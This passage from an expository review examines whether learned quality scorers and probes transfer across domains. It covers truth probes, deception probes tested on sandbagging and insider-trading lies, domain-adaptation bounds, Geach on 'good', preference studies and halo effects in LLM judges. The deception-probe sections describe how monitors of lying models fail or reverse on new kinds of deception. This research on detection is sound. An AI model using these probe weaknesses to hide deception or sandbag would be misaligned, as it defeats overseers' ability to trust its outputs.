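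They also prove why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the spread within each group. If the groups are of equal size, the scores are Gaussian and the best probe separates the groups almost perfectly, then:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

c ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. AUROC and c both level off in nearly the same way as s grows, so AUROC rises almost linearly with c. A cosine of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 67% agreement in the table above. The AUROC is higher because it compares clearly true statements with clearly false ones, whereas pairs drawn from a continuous range include many near ties.

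The proof makes the R² of 0.98 less impressive as a forecast. The Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC both depend on s, so the cosine is close to being the AUROC in another form. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about its own check, where the R² was 0.67 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.41 for the ordinary one. Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine also requires a reference direction, which normally comes from labels in the target domain, and a developer who has those labels can measure the scorer's accuracy directly. The relationship is looser, with an R² of 0.79, when the reference direction is a difference of means.

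Estimating Σ requires only unlabeled material, so before paying for any labels, a developer can check whether work in the new domain varies in ways that the training material did not.

How well a direction transfers depends on the model's training as well as on the data. Before chat training, probes for the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies in two Llama models with an AUROC of 0.74. After chat training, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. A direction that transfers in one version of a model may therefore fail to transfer after further training, even on the same test data.

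### Failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

A probe trained on one domain learns whatever separates good from bad examples there, which can be a mixture of a general feature and one specific to that domain. The sycophancy result therefore doesn't show that the model has no general direction for truth.

For example, suppose correct answers differ from incorrect ones by (1, 2) in one dataset and by (1, −2) in another, where the entries stand for correctness and length. A probe trained on the first dataset might learn the weights (1, 2). On the second dataset, it would score the correct answer below the incorrect one by 3 points (1 − 4 = −3), so it would get every pair wrong. The same happens when the probe is trained on the second dataset and tested on the first. The direction (1, 0), which ignores length, gets every pair right in both datasets.

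Something similar happens with negated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of sentence, so a researcher who tested only an early layer would have missed the general direction.

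Ying and colleagues looked for general directions by training one probe on all their domains at once. It did about as well in each domain as the best probe from any single domain, including on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. They then used concept erasure, which removes from the activations the information that a linear probe could use to predict a label. Their version, Stratified INLP, has two stages:

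1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations, and train another on what remains. Repeating this gives several general directions at right angles to one another.
2. Remove the general directions, along with any shared by only some of the domains. Then train a probe on each domain separately, so that it can use only what is left.

The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate in every domain. The directions from the second stage mostly worked well in their own domain and were near chance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues also used another erasure method, LEACE, to remove everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth, and then retrained the probes. The retrained probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others. In a simple model fitted to these results, the directions shared by three to six of the domains were the most important.

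With thousands of dimensions available, the probe trained on all domains could have added together several directions, each active in only one domain. The combined direction would work in every training domain but could still fail in a new one. Leaving one domain out of training entirely would be a stronger test, both for this probe and for scorers trained jointly on several kinds of work.

The steering results fit this doubt. Ying and colleagues added directions to a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a plausible wrong answer. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and testing on factual questions favours directions trained on facts. Still, the result resembles that for the preference vector in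 Qwen, which predicted choices without steering them.

### Deception probes

Other studies from 2026 test probes for deception, and their results range from perfect transfer to complete reversal. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes, using three kinds of lie: false answers the model was instructed to give, lies told in roleplay, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of lie it was trained on. The table shows the AUROC on the other kinds.

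| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed → belief | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay → instructed | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay → belief | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief → instructed | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
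| Average | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The table supports this only for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, because the average rises slightly up to 12 billion. A separate summary in the paper gives higher averages than the table for the two largest models. Even at 27 billion, the low average in the table comes mainly from reversals, such as the AUROC of 0.147, rather than from a missing signal.

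The probe for instructed lies may detect the instruction more than the lie. When instructed to lie, the model still gave the correct answer in 29–41% of cases, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probe flagged these correct answers as reliably as the actual lies. A quality scorer could similarly detect the prompt more than the quality if, say, all the good stories in its training data came from one prompt and all the bad ones from another.

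The same problem complicates the best transfer result. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on lies about geography and got an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. Every other combination of the three topics also scored 1.0. But all the lies used the same roleplay template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so a detector of the template would also score 1.0. The average fell to 0.821 with different templates for training and testing and a different model family. This is still well above chance, which suggests that the template explains only part of the result.

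*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained only on what it calls contextual falsehoods also detected introspective falsehoods, which are about the model itself. The AUROC was at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model.

If a probe fails because it mixes general and local features, removing the local ones should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They split the activations on roleplay lies into 100 principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most, then retrained the probe on selected components.

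| Method | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

All the probes learned their weights from roleplay data alone and differed only in which components they used. For the middle row, a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. This selection used no target data and closed 78% of the gap between the other two rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Choosing the components that the original probe relied on most gave no improvement, so the components that best separated the training examples were not the ones that transferred.

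Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also narrowed the choice of direction, by having a model play honest and deceptive characters and training probes on only three dimensions along which the characters differed. This improved transfer for most pairs of datasets. Al Zami and colleagues extended the idea to larger models, using the difference between the average deceptive and honest character as a single direction. On Llama 3.3 70B, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset's full activations. On a Qwen model, however, the direction did worse than the probes (0.453 against 0.559).

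A control for wording suggests that the direction for Llama was tracking wording rather than lying. Some lies and some honest answers in the data consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The direction did no better than the best random directions at telling these lies from the honest answers.

One response is to use a different probe for each type of deception instead of a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032 over a baseline, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is optimistic because it comes from picking the best probe for each type after seeing the results.

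### A bound on the error in a new domain

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues separates the reasons a scorer can fail. In the form given by *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), leaving out a term for limited sample size, it is:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Here the errors are the shares of pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly. The term ½d measures content shift. It is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how often any two scorers of the same type disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error that any single scorer of that type can achieve:

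λ = minimum over all scorers of (source error + target error)

In the poetry example, suppose the source domain uses the helpfulness standard on material that varies little in explicitness (a variance of 0.01), and the target domain uses the editor's standard on material that varies a lot (a variance of 1). The helpfulness scorer makes no errors in the source domain. It disagrees with the editor on 19% of pairs in the source domain and 80% in the target domain, and no other two directions show a noticeably larger change, so ½d is about 61 points. The editor's direction has the lowest combined error across the two domains, with no errors in the target domain and 19% in the source, so λ is 19%. The bound is therefore 0 + 61 + 19 = 80%, which is also the scorer's actual error in the target domain.

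The bound is rarely this tight in practice, and estimating λ requires labels from both domains. The bound is mainly useful for showing which remedy could work. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a meaningful bound must cover differences in both the material and the labeling. Training a model to represent both domains similarly can reduce d, but it can discard information needed for correct labeling. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that researchers often assume λ is tiny, even though one popular method of this kind produced features with a much higher λ than an ordinary pretrained network.

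In the truthfulness study, λ was small because one probe did well in every domain. The failures on sycophancy therefore came from what the probes had learned in training, and broader training data could fix them. But helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on dangerous requests, where any scorer that ranks a pair correctly by one standard ranks it incorrectly by the other. Its two error rates on those pairs add up to 100%, however much data it is trained on, unless the input also states which standard applies.

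## Is quality the same thing in every domain?

More varied training data can help a scorer that learned the wrong features, but it doesn't help when two domains apply conflicting standards. How often standards conflict depends partly on what quality is. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied what quality is, and since 2025 researchers have also measured how criteria differ across large collections of preferences.

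### What a single scale assumes

A score places every item on one number line, so for any two items either one is better or they tie. Suppose an editor can't say whether a certain sonnet is better or worse than a certain short story. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a misplaced comma in the sonnet would make it the better piece, which few editors would accept. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and some take it to show that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. The argument isn't decisive, because the correction may make the sonnet better by too little for the editor to notice.

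A number line also makes preferences transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how often A beats C, because it converts score differences into win rates. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, each leads the next by 1 point, so A leads C by 2 points and should win 88% of the time.

A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when no member's are. Suppose three editors rank three poems as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two editors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all nine pairwise votes gives the poems equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, although 67% of the editors prefer the same poem in each pair.

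The scorer applies the same weights w to every text, so a given change in the activations h has the same effect on the score of a poem, a proof or a recipe. The score can still reflect different standards for different kinds of text, because h comes from a large network that processes the text first. If that network identifies the kind of text and encodes in h how well the text meets the standard for that kind, w only has to extract that information.

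### A good–bad dimension in everyday judgements

The best-known evidence for a general dimension of evaluation comes from the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), they had people rate concepts as varied as a boulder, a symphony and sin on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. They called this method the semantic differential. They then used factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that explain why some ratings rise and fall together. Across many concepts, the largest factor was evaluation, from good to bad, followed by potency and activity.

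If people's reactions to very different things share one main dimension, a language model trained on what people write could plausibly learn it. A scorer trained on a narrow set of preferences might then learn that general dimension along with those preferences.

Osgood and colleagues also warned that the meaning of a scale changes with the concept being rated. "Soft", for instance, is praise for a pillow but a complaint about a hammer. They found that people tended to use the other scales as further ways of saying good or bad when rating emotionally charged concepts.

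A bigger obstacle to applying their result to scorers is that the people who rated symphonies above sin were expressing an attitude to symphonies in general, not comparing one symphony with another. A dimension that separates symphonies from sins could therefore be useless for ranking symphonies.

### A good knife and a good poem

The philosopher Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that nothing is simply good, only a good example of some kind of thing. He points out that "this is a red car" splits into two independent claims, because one observer could see that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. But nobody can learn that something is good, learn separately that it is a car, and combine the two to conclude that it is a good car. Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective and "good" an attributive one. "Big" is also attributive, since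 a big flea is not a big animal.

Good things need not share any ordinary property. The features that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, and the same is presumably true of poems and proofs.

In a linear scorer, an input that is 1 for poems and 0 for everything else only adds a constant to every poem's score, so it does not change the ranking of poems. To rank poems by standards specific to poetry, the scorer has to weight its other features differently for poems.

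However, Geach did not conclude that "good" is ambiguous. He compared it to "square of". We can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but squaring is still one operation. Similarly, "good" could be one operation that takes a kind of thing and returns the standard for it. A network that performed this operation could represent the result along a single direction. Geach's argument therefore counts against a scorer that rewards the same features in every domain, but not against one that first identifies the kind of thing it is scoring.

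Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, replies that "good" also has a predicative use. A nuclear missile can be an excellent missile and still be a bad thing. The people who rated sin as bad presumably used "bad" this way too, since they didn't mean that sin is a poor example of its kind. Pigden connects the two uses through the idea of meeting requirements. A good X is or does what people require of Xs, and a good thing meets whatever requirements the context supplies. Danielsson, writing fifty years after Geach, still defends the claim that "good" is always attributive.

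On both views, a judge has to know the requirements before assessing the work. Geach thought the requirements come from the kind of thing being judged. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't know what a good one would be, but Geach argued that once we understand what something is, the standard doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. That is persuasive for knives and stomachs, which have a function. Pigden also allows requirements to come from convention, morality or a person's own interests, which seems closer to how people judge stories and research. Two groups of readers could then agree that a text is a short story but require different things of it.

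### Many directions in one preference dataset

One way to look for separate standards in preference data is to split the data into several directions. Luo and colleagues did this with 550,000 preference pairs, using the difference in activations for each pair:

z = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. If h has 2,048 entries, PCA can return 2,048 directions, and each can serve as the w of a separate reward model.

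PCA returns as many directions as z has entries, so finding 2,048 directions is not evidence of 2,048 different preferences. The directions also depend little on the preference labels. PCA works from products of the entries of z, and these products stay the same when swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes z to −z. The labels affect the directions only through the average of z, which the researchers subtract at the start. The components therefore mainly describe how responses differ, and preferences come in afterwards, when someone picks the sign and weight of each component.

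Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect PCA and reward training to find similar directions. They approximate the training objective for small scores, using the logistic function σ:

1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ + cx

With a penalty of strength p on the length of w, they find that the best w satisfies:

Σw = (2p/c)w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of z. The equation has the form that defines a principal component, but its only solution is w = 0, because the constant c is −¼, which makes 2p/c negative, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Luo and colleagues present the equation as a connection to principal components, not an equivalence, but even that claim is too strong. The zero solution is unsurprising, because subtracting the average of z removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is much of what a reward model learns from.

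The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results, which are better. In the smaller of two reward models, the first component scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a conventionally trained head (73.3%). One other component was the most accurate for humour and user-friendliness, and another was the most accurate for storytelling and linguistic creativity.

Luo and colleagues also used five labeled examples of each quality to weight 100 components, instead of picking the best component on the test set. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy across five qualities from 71.4% to 90.0%. However, the same procedure with random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from fitting the weights to each quality. For a larger model, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.1%, compared with 87.5% for the better of two sets of random directions.

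The fitted weights suggest that qualities fall into a few families. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and linguistic creativity, but at −0.35 with those for scientific rigour. A scorer could therefore transfer well from stories to jokes but badly from stories to science. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests reward models on six dimensions of preference, reports that the models often have trouble capturing several dimensions at once.

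### Shared and domain-specific weights

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) estimated how much of people's preferences a set of weights shared across domains can predict. Five of its eight domains came from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations. The other three were programming questions from Stack Overflow, a safety dataset and UltraFeedback. Upvotes determined the preferred answer in the Reddit and Stack Overflow domains, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

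They had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read examples from each domain and propose concepts that might explain the choices, such as clarity or, for food, suggesting changes to a recipe. For each relevant concept, Gemini then marked a pair +1 if the first response was better in that respect, −1 if the second was, and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression predicted the preferred response from these marks:

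weights in domain d = b + s(d)

All domains share the weights b, and s(d) contains the departures specific to domain d. Training minimises both the errors of the combined weights and the errors of b alone, while a penalty pushes unnecessary weights to zero. The errors of b alone matter because a new domain has no s(d) yet, so only b is available to score it.

The table shows how accurately this model and simpler versions predict human preferences. For the last column, Calderon and colleagues trained on seven domains and tested on the eighth.

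| Weights | Domains seen in training | New domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared only | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Separate for each domain | 63.6% | not applicable |
| Shared and domain-specific | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| The same, without scoring b separately | 65.1% | 62.1% |

Shared weights alone beat chance by 12.3 points, about four fifths of the full model's 15.5. This is the best quantitative support here for a common standard. But even the full model gets more than a third of the choices wrong, so the concepts leave out much of what people responded to. Six of the eight domains also consist of answers on public forums, which vary much less than poems, proofs and recipes do.

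Calderon and colleagues fitted the same model to the choices of 11 AI judges and reward models. Domain-specific weights improved predictions of the AI choices by less than half a point on average, compared with 3.2 points for human choices. This suggests that the AI scorers applied a more uniform standard across domains than the people whose preferences they were supposed to predict. GPT-4o also gave high weight to accuracy and factuality, which had no weight in the human choices, perhaps because Reddit users often can't check an answer.

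The weights seem to capture a real difference between what people value and what a judge values. When a judge's choice changed with the order of the responses, the researchers picked the response that did better on the concepts that people valued more than the judge did. This raised agreement with people on those pairs by 4.0 to 10.8 points, compared with 1.7 to 5.2 points for randomly chosen concepts.

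Many of the concepts with the largest weights were specific to one domain, yet the gain in accuracy was small, probably because these concepts overlap with the shared ones. For example, an answer that suggests a useful change to a recipe probably also looks helpful and clear, so the shared concepts can predict the same choice. Weights may also vary within a domain. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits a similar linear model to AI judges, notes that these judges may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next.

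### What checks and rubrics miss

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and covers more of the fields where people disagree about quality. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, with 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The study collected judgements that people had already made for their own purposes. Some are decisions by gatekeepers, such as accepting a paper, others are selections by experts, such as awarding a prize, and the rest are community signals, such as votes and citations. Most of the 317 million are vote and engagement totals, and only 16 million are individually recorded.

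Spangher and colleagues divide a preference into four parts:

preference = what programs can check + what rubrics can state + what only a trained model captures + noise and personal taste

They measured the first three by training three models for each task. One sees only the results of programs, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. Another also sees ratings from a language model that applies written criteria, such as whether every step of a proof follows from the last. The full model is trained on the text as well as these results and ratings. The difference between the last two is the articulability gap, the part of the preference that the full model predicts and the stated criteria don't:

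articulability gap = AUROC of the full model − AUROC of programs and rubrics

The relative gap is the difference in AUROC between the full model and the programs and rubrics, divided by the full model's lead over chance (0.5). For upvotes on stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the AUROC is 0.792 for the full model and 0.665 for programs and rubrics. The difference of 0.127 is 43.5% of the full model's lead of 0.292. The table gives the relative gap for some of the tasks.

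| Domain | What the models predict | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Which answer the asker accepts | 8.3% |
| Mathematics | Votes on answers | 25.5% |
| Law and policy | Whether a US agency responds to a public comment | 13.3% |
| Law and policy | Whether the comment changes the rule | 14.5% |
| Humour | Staff picks in a hashtag joke contest | 12.5% |
| Humour | Upvotes on jokes | 15.0% |
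| Academia | Prizes | 36.0% |
| Academia | Acceptance at a conference | 39.4% |
| Academia | Citations | 41.7% |
| Fiction | Upvotes on stories | 43.5% |

Coding tasks ranged from 8% to 28%. Spangher and colleagues report that checks and rubrics together capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although some individual tasks fall below that.

In humour, surprisingly, written criteria such as misdirection explained most of what readers liked, while programs captured only 34% of what those criteria did. In mathematics, programs that checked correctness predicted which answer the asker would accept with an AUROC of at most 0.55, against about 0.65 for written criteria such as a brief and clear argument. People who ask mathematical questions evidently want more than a correct answer, or at least more than these programs could verify.

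Badly worded criteria or a weak judge model can't easily explain a gap of 0.127 in AUROC. Spangher and colleagues estimated that perfecting the instructions would add at most 0.05, and a better judge at most 0.031. They also looked for more criteria until new ones added almost nothing. The criteria could still be incomplete, however, because they came from language models or existing guides, and no expert in the field wrote a rubric for the study.

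The size of the gap also depends on which features count as relevant to quality. When the researchers removed the influence of features they considered irrelevant, the full model's AUROC on the Reddit stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. If the AUROC for programs and rubrics stayed at 0.665, the relative gap would shrink from 43.5% to about 28%, which could change the ranking of fields.

The part of quality that rubrics miss could be similar in every field, so a gap between the full model and the rubrics doesn't show that two fields have different standards. Two annotators compared texts that the full model rated much higher than the rubrics did with texts where the model and rubrics agreed more closely. Across tasks, they often noted clear writing, a twist or novelty. These are general virtues, although two people's descriptions are fairly weak evidence.

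Even if every field values novelty, a scorer can't detect it without information about existing work in the field. Spangher and colleagues tested this by also giving the rubric model the outcomes of the most similar texts in the training data. This closed 46% of the gap for citations and none of it for upvotes on jokes. The outcomes of similar papers alone predicted citations better (0.739) than all the stated criteria did (0.627). A paper's success therefore depends partly on its relation to other papers, and a scorer trained on another field is unlikely to have that information.

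### Choosing between works

Spangher and colleagues also measured how the gap affects a scorer's ability to pick one item from a group, such as the best answer to a question. They define selection regret as the share of groups in which the full model picks the item that people chose, minus the same share for the rubric model. A regret of 0.171 means that the full model picks that item in about 17 more groups out of 100. The last column below shows how often each model picked it in the groups where the two models disagree.

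| Task | Selection regret | Full model right : rubric model right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | 0.171 | 4.4 : 1 |
| Conference acceptance | 0.109 | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted answers in mathematics | 0.067 | 1.4 : 1 |
| Conference spotlights | 0.065 | 1.3 : 1 |
| Upvotes on stories | 0.061 | 1.5 : 1 |

Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks. A small AUROC gap doesn't guarantee a small regret, because regret depends on how close the best candidates are. In mathematics, for example, the gap is smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the regret is much larger (about 0.07 against 0.014).

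On AI-written stories, the rubric model gave more credit for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. People did not rate those stories, so the comparison doesn't show which model judges quality better. The human choices in the table are more informative, and they favour the full model.

### Different standards for the same work

The clearest evidence that quality has no single standard comes from works judged in two ways. Spangher and colleagues used 2,202 academic papers labeled for both citations and expert selection. They ranked 171 features (154 written criteria and 17 surface features) twice, first by how well each predicted citations and then by how well each predicted expert selection. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62). The papers and features were the same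 both times, so the rankings differ because the measure of quality changed.

The figure probably understates the agreement somewhat, because many features must have almost no predictive power and their order is largely due to chance. One could check this by ranking the features for citations separately on each half of the papers. If those two rankings had a correlation of only 0.6, then 0.47 would look quite high. The closest available comparison comes from regulation, where the correlation was 0.76 between the features that predict whether a public comment changes a rule and those that predict whether the agency agrees with it.

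Online communities in the same field also apply different standards. Spangher and colleagues trained models to predict which posts moderators would remove from nine Reddit forums, using the same criteria and judge throughout. For four forums about books and long-form writing, a joint model reached an AUROC of 0.606, while separate models for each forum reached 0.696 to 0.837. For five forums related to humour, the joint model reached 0.714 and the separate models 0.727 to 0.802.

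Part of this improvement may come from an easier comparison, because the joint figure also includes comparisons between posts from different forums. Testing the joint model within each forum would separate the two effects. In eight other tasks, however, fitting separate models to subfields did not close the gap. For the Reddit stories, the gap was 0.126 with separate models and 0.124 with a single one. Moderators enforce each forum's own rules, so differences between forums are probably larger in moderation than in most other kinds of judgement.

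How well stated criteria capture a preference also depends on how people express it. Across the dataset, the criteria captured expert selections best and community votes worst. In fiction, they captured everything the full model could predict about which stories appear on best-of lists, but only 57% of what it could predict about upvotes. The gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues suggest that large groups develop shared norms that are hard to put into words. Alternatively, a large group may contain several standards, and its total vote may follow none of them exactly, as with the three editors.

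Criteria therefore differ within a field as well as between fields. This limits Geach's claim that the kind of thing fixes the standard, because identifying a text as a research paper doesn't determine whether a scorer should look for what wins prizes or what attracts citations. As *JudgeProfile* argues, someone has to specify whose standards a judge should follow, however well it perceives the qualities of the work.

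These results don't establish how much the differences matter for transfer. Spangher and colleagues' gaps and regrets come from models trained for the task on which they were tested, and a correlation of 0.47 between rankings of features doesn't translate directly into an accuracy. A researcher could test transfer directly on the 2,202 papers with both labels by training one scorer on expert selections and another on citations, then testing both on each label using held-out papers. Because the papers would be the same, any loss beyond the in-domain ceiling would come from the change of criterion.

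## When ratings of different qualities rise and fall together, what is being measured?

When a scorer rates several qualities separately, the ratings are often nearly interchangeable. In the study of agent skills, for instance, scores for five qualities predicted a skill's usefulness almost equally well. Factor analysis of such ratings finds a strong general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among them. This factor may or may not measure overall quality. If it does, it is the most promising thing for a scorer to carry from one domain to another.

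Suppose a judge model rates 100 stories for originality and clarity, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation alone can't distinguish between three explanations. Skilled writers may tend to produce stories that are both original and clear. There may be a halo effect, in which the judge's overall assessment of each story influences both ratings. Or both ratings may simply reflect the story's length.

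The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo effects in 1920, citing a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and their voices, which seemed unreasonably high. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a high correlation alone can't prove a halo, because the two qualities might really be related. They proposed a test that needs more than one kind of rater.

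### Two qualities and two kinds of rater

The multitrait-multimethod matrix contains all the correlations among several qualities, each measured by several methods. In the smallest version, editors and a judge model both rate the same stories for originality and clarity. This gives four sets of ratings and six correlations, which fall into three types. The table shows invented values for three situations.

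| Ratings compared | Distinct qualities | Halo | Common factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same quality, different raters (editors' originality and judge's originality) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Different qualities, same rater (judge's originality and judge's clarity) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Different qualities, different raters (editors' originality and judge's clarity) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

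In the "distinct qualities" column, the editors and the judge agree about originality, which is evidence of convergent validity. Their originality ratings are only weakly related to clarity, which is evidence of discriminant validity. In the "halo" column, the judge's originality ratings are much closer to its own clarity ratings than to the editors' originality ratings.

A simple additive model explains these patterns:

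rating = G + Q + H + noise

G is whatever raises all the ratings of a story, from both kinds of rater. Q is specific to one quality, and H is one rater's overall impression. If the parts are independent and each rating has a variance of 1, then:

same quality, different raters = var(G) + var(Q)

different qualities, same rater = var(G) + var(H)

different qualities, different raters = var(G)

Subtracting the last line from each of the other two gives the contributions of Q and H. In the "halo" column, the specific quality accounts for 0.10 of the variance and the rater's impression for 0.55. Campbell and Fiske illustrate their method with made-up correlations of 0.57, 0.51 and 0.22. The same subtraction gives 0.35 for the quality and 0.29 for the method of measurement.

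Real data often looked worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. For four traits, including these two, classmates' ratings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The word-association test was unreliable, which lowers any correlation with it. But if the two methods had agreed perfectly about courtesy, that unreliability would still have left a correlation of about 0.48, and the observed correlation was 0.13.

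The matrix isn't enough to fully explain the "common factor" column. G may be real overall quality, but it also includes anything else both kinds of rater respond to, such as length. The more the two methods differ, the fewer irrelevant influences they are likely to share.

Two judge models are therefore a poor choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. On all seven collections of graded ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer; if their errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but a halo common to both models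 would be included in G and mistaken for overall quality.

### High correlations among a judge's criteria

Language-model judges' ratings on different criteria can correlate very strongly. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one response. Although they were told not to mix criteria, the average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

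The correlations alone don't establish this, because there was no second kind of rater to compare with. The answers also came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. A very weak model gives answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly written, so even a perfect judge's ratings of these qualities would be strongly correlated.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a related statistic, internal consistency, depends heavily on the material being judged. Internal consistency rises when answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the others too. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten elements, internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so the value mostly reflected the answers. In simulations with the judge's error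 rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends calculating the same statistic on trusted labels for the same material. Doing this for Arena-Hard Auto would show how much of the 0.93 would remain with a perfect judge.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the five ratings left 26% of the variation in the judge's overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. If one overall impression drove both the ratings and the verdicts, the ratings should predict the verdicts better than this. Output errors probably account for part of the DeepSeek figure, since about 13% to 17% of its ratings were unusable and counted as "no preference". Even so, a developer couldn't rely on DeepSeek's ratings to explain its verdicts.

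A halo can also make a judge look better at rating specific qualities than it is. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) had three language models rate 140 English essays, nearly all by language learners, on ten aspects such as complexity and logicality. They also asked the models for only an overall score. The overall scores correlated strongly with human ratings of the aspects, in some cases more strongly than the models' ratings of those same aspects did. A high correlation with human ratings of logicality is therefore weak evidence that a model has assessed an essay's logic.

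Bannò and colleagues propose comparing a writer's rating on each aspect with that writer's own average across all ten. If an essay is good overall but its logic is relatively weak, a useful rater should identify the logic as the weak point. The comparison removes the effect of general ability, which raises all ten ratings, and of any halo that affects every aspect equally. On several aspects, the models were better than a single human rater at finding relative weaknesses, while the human raters were better at finding relative strengths. The models therefore detect something specific to individual aspects. However, the human raters gave their overall score first, which could have introduced a halo into the reference ratings too.

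### Do language models have more halo than people?

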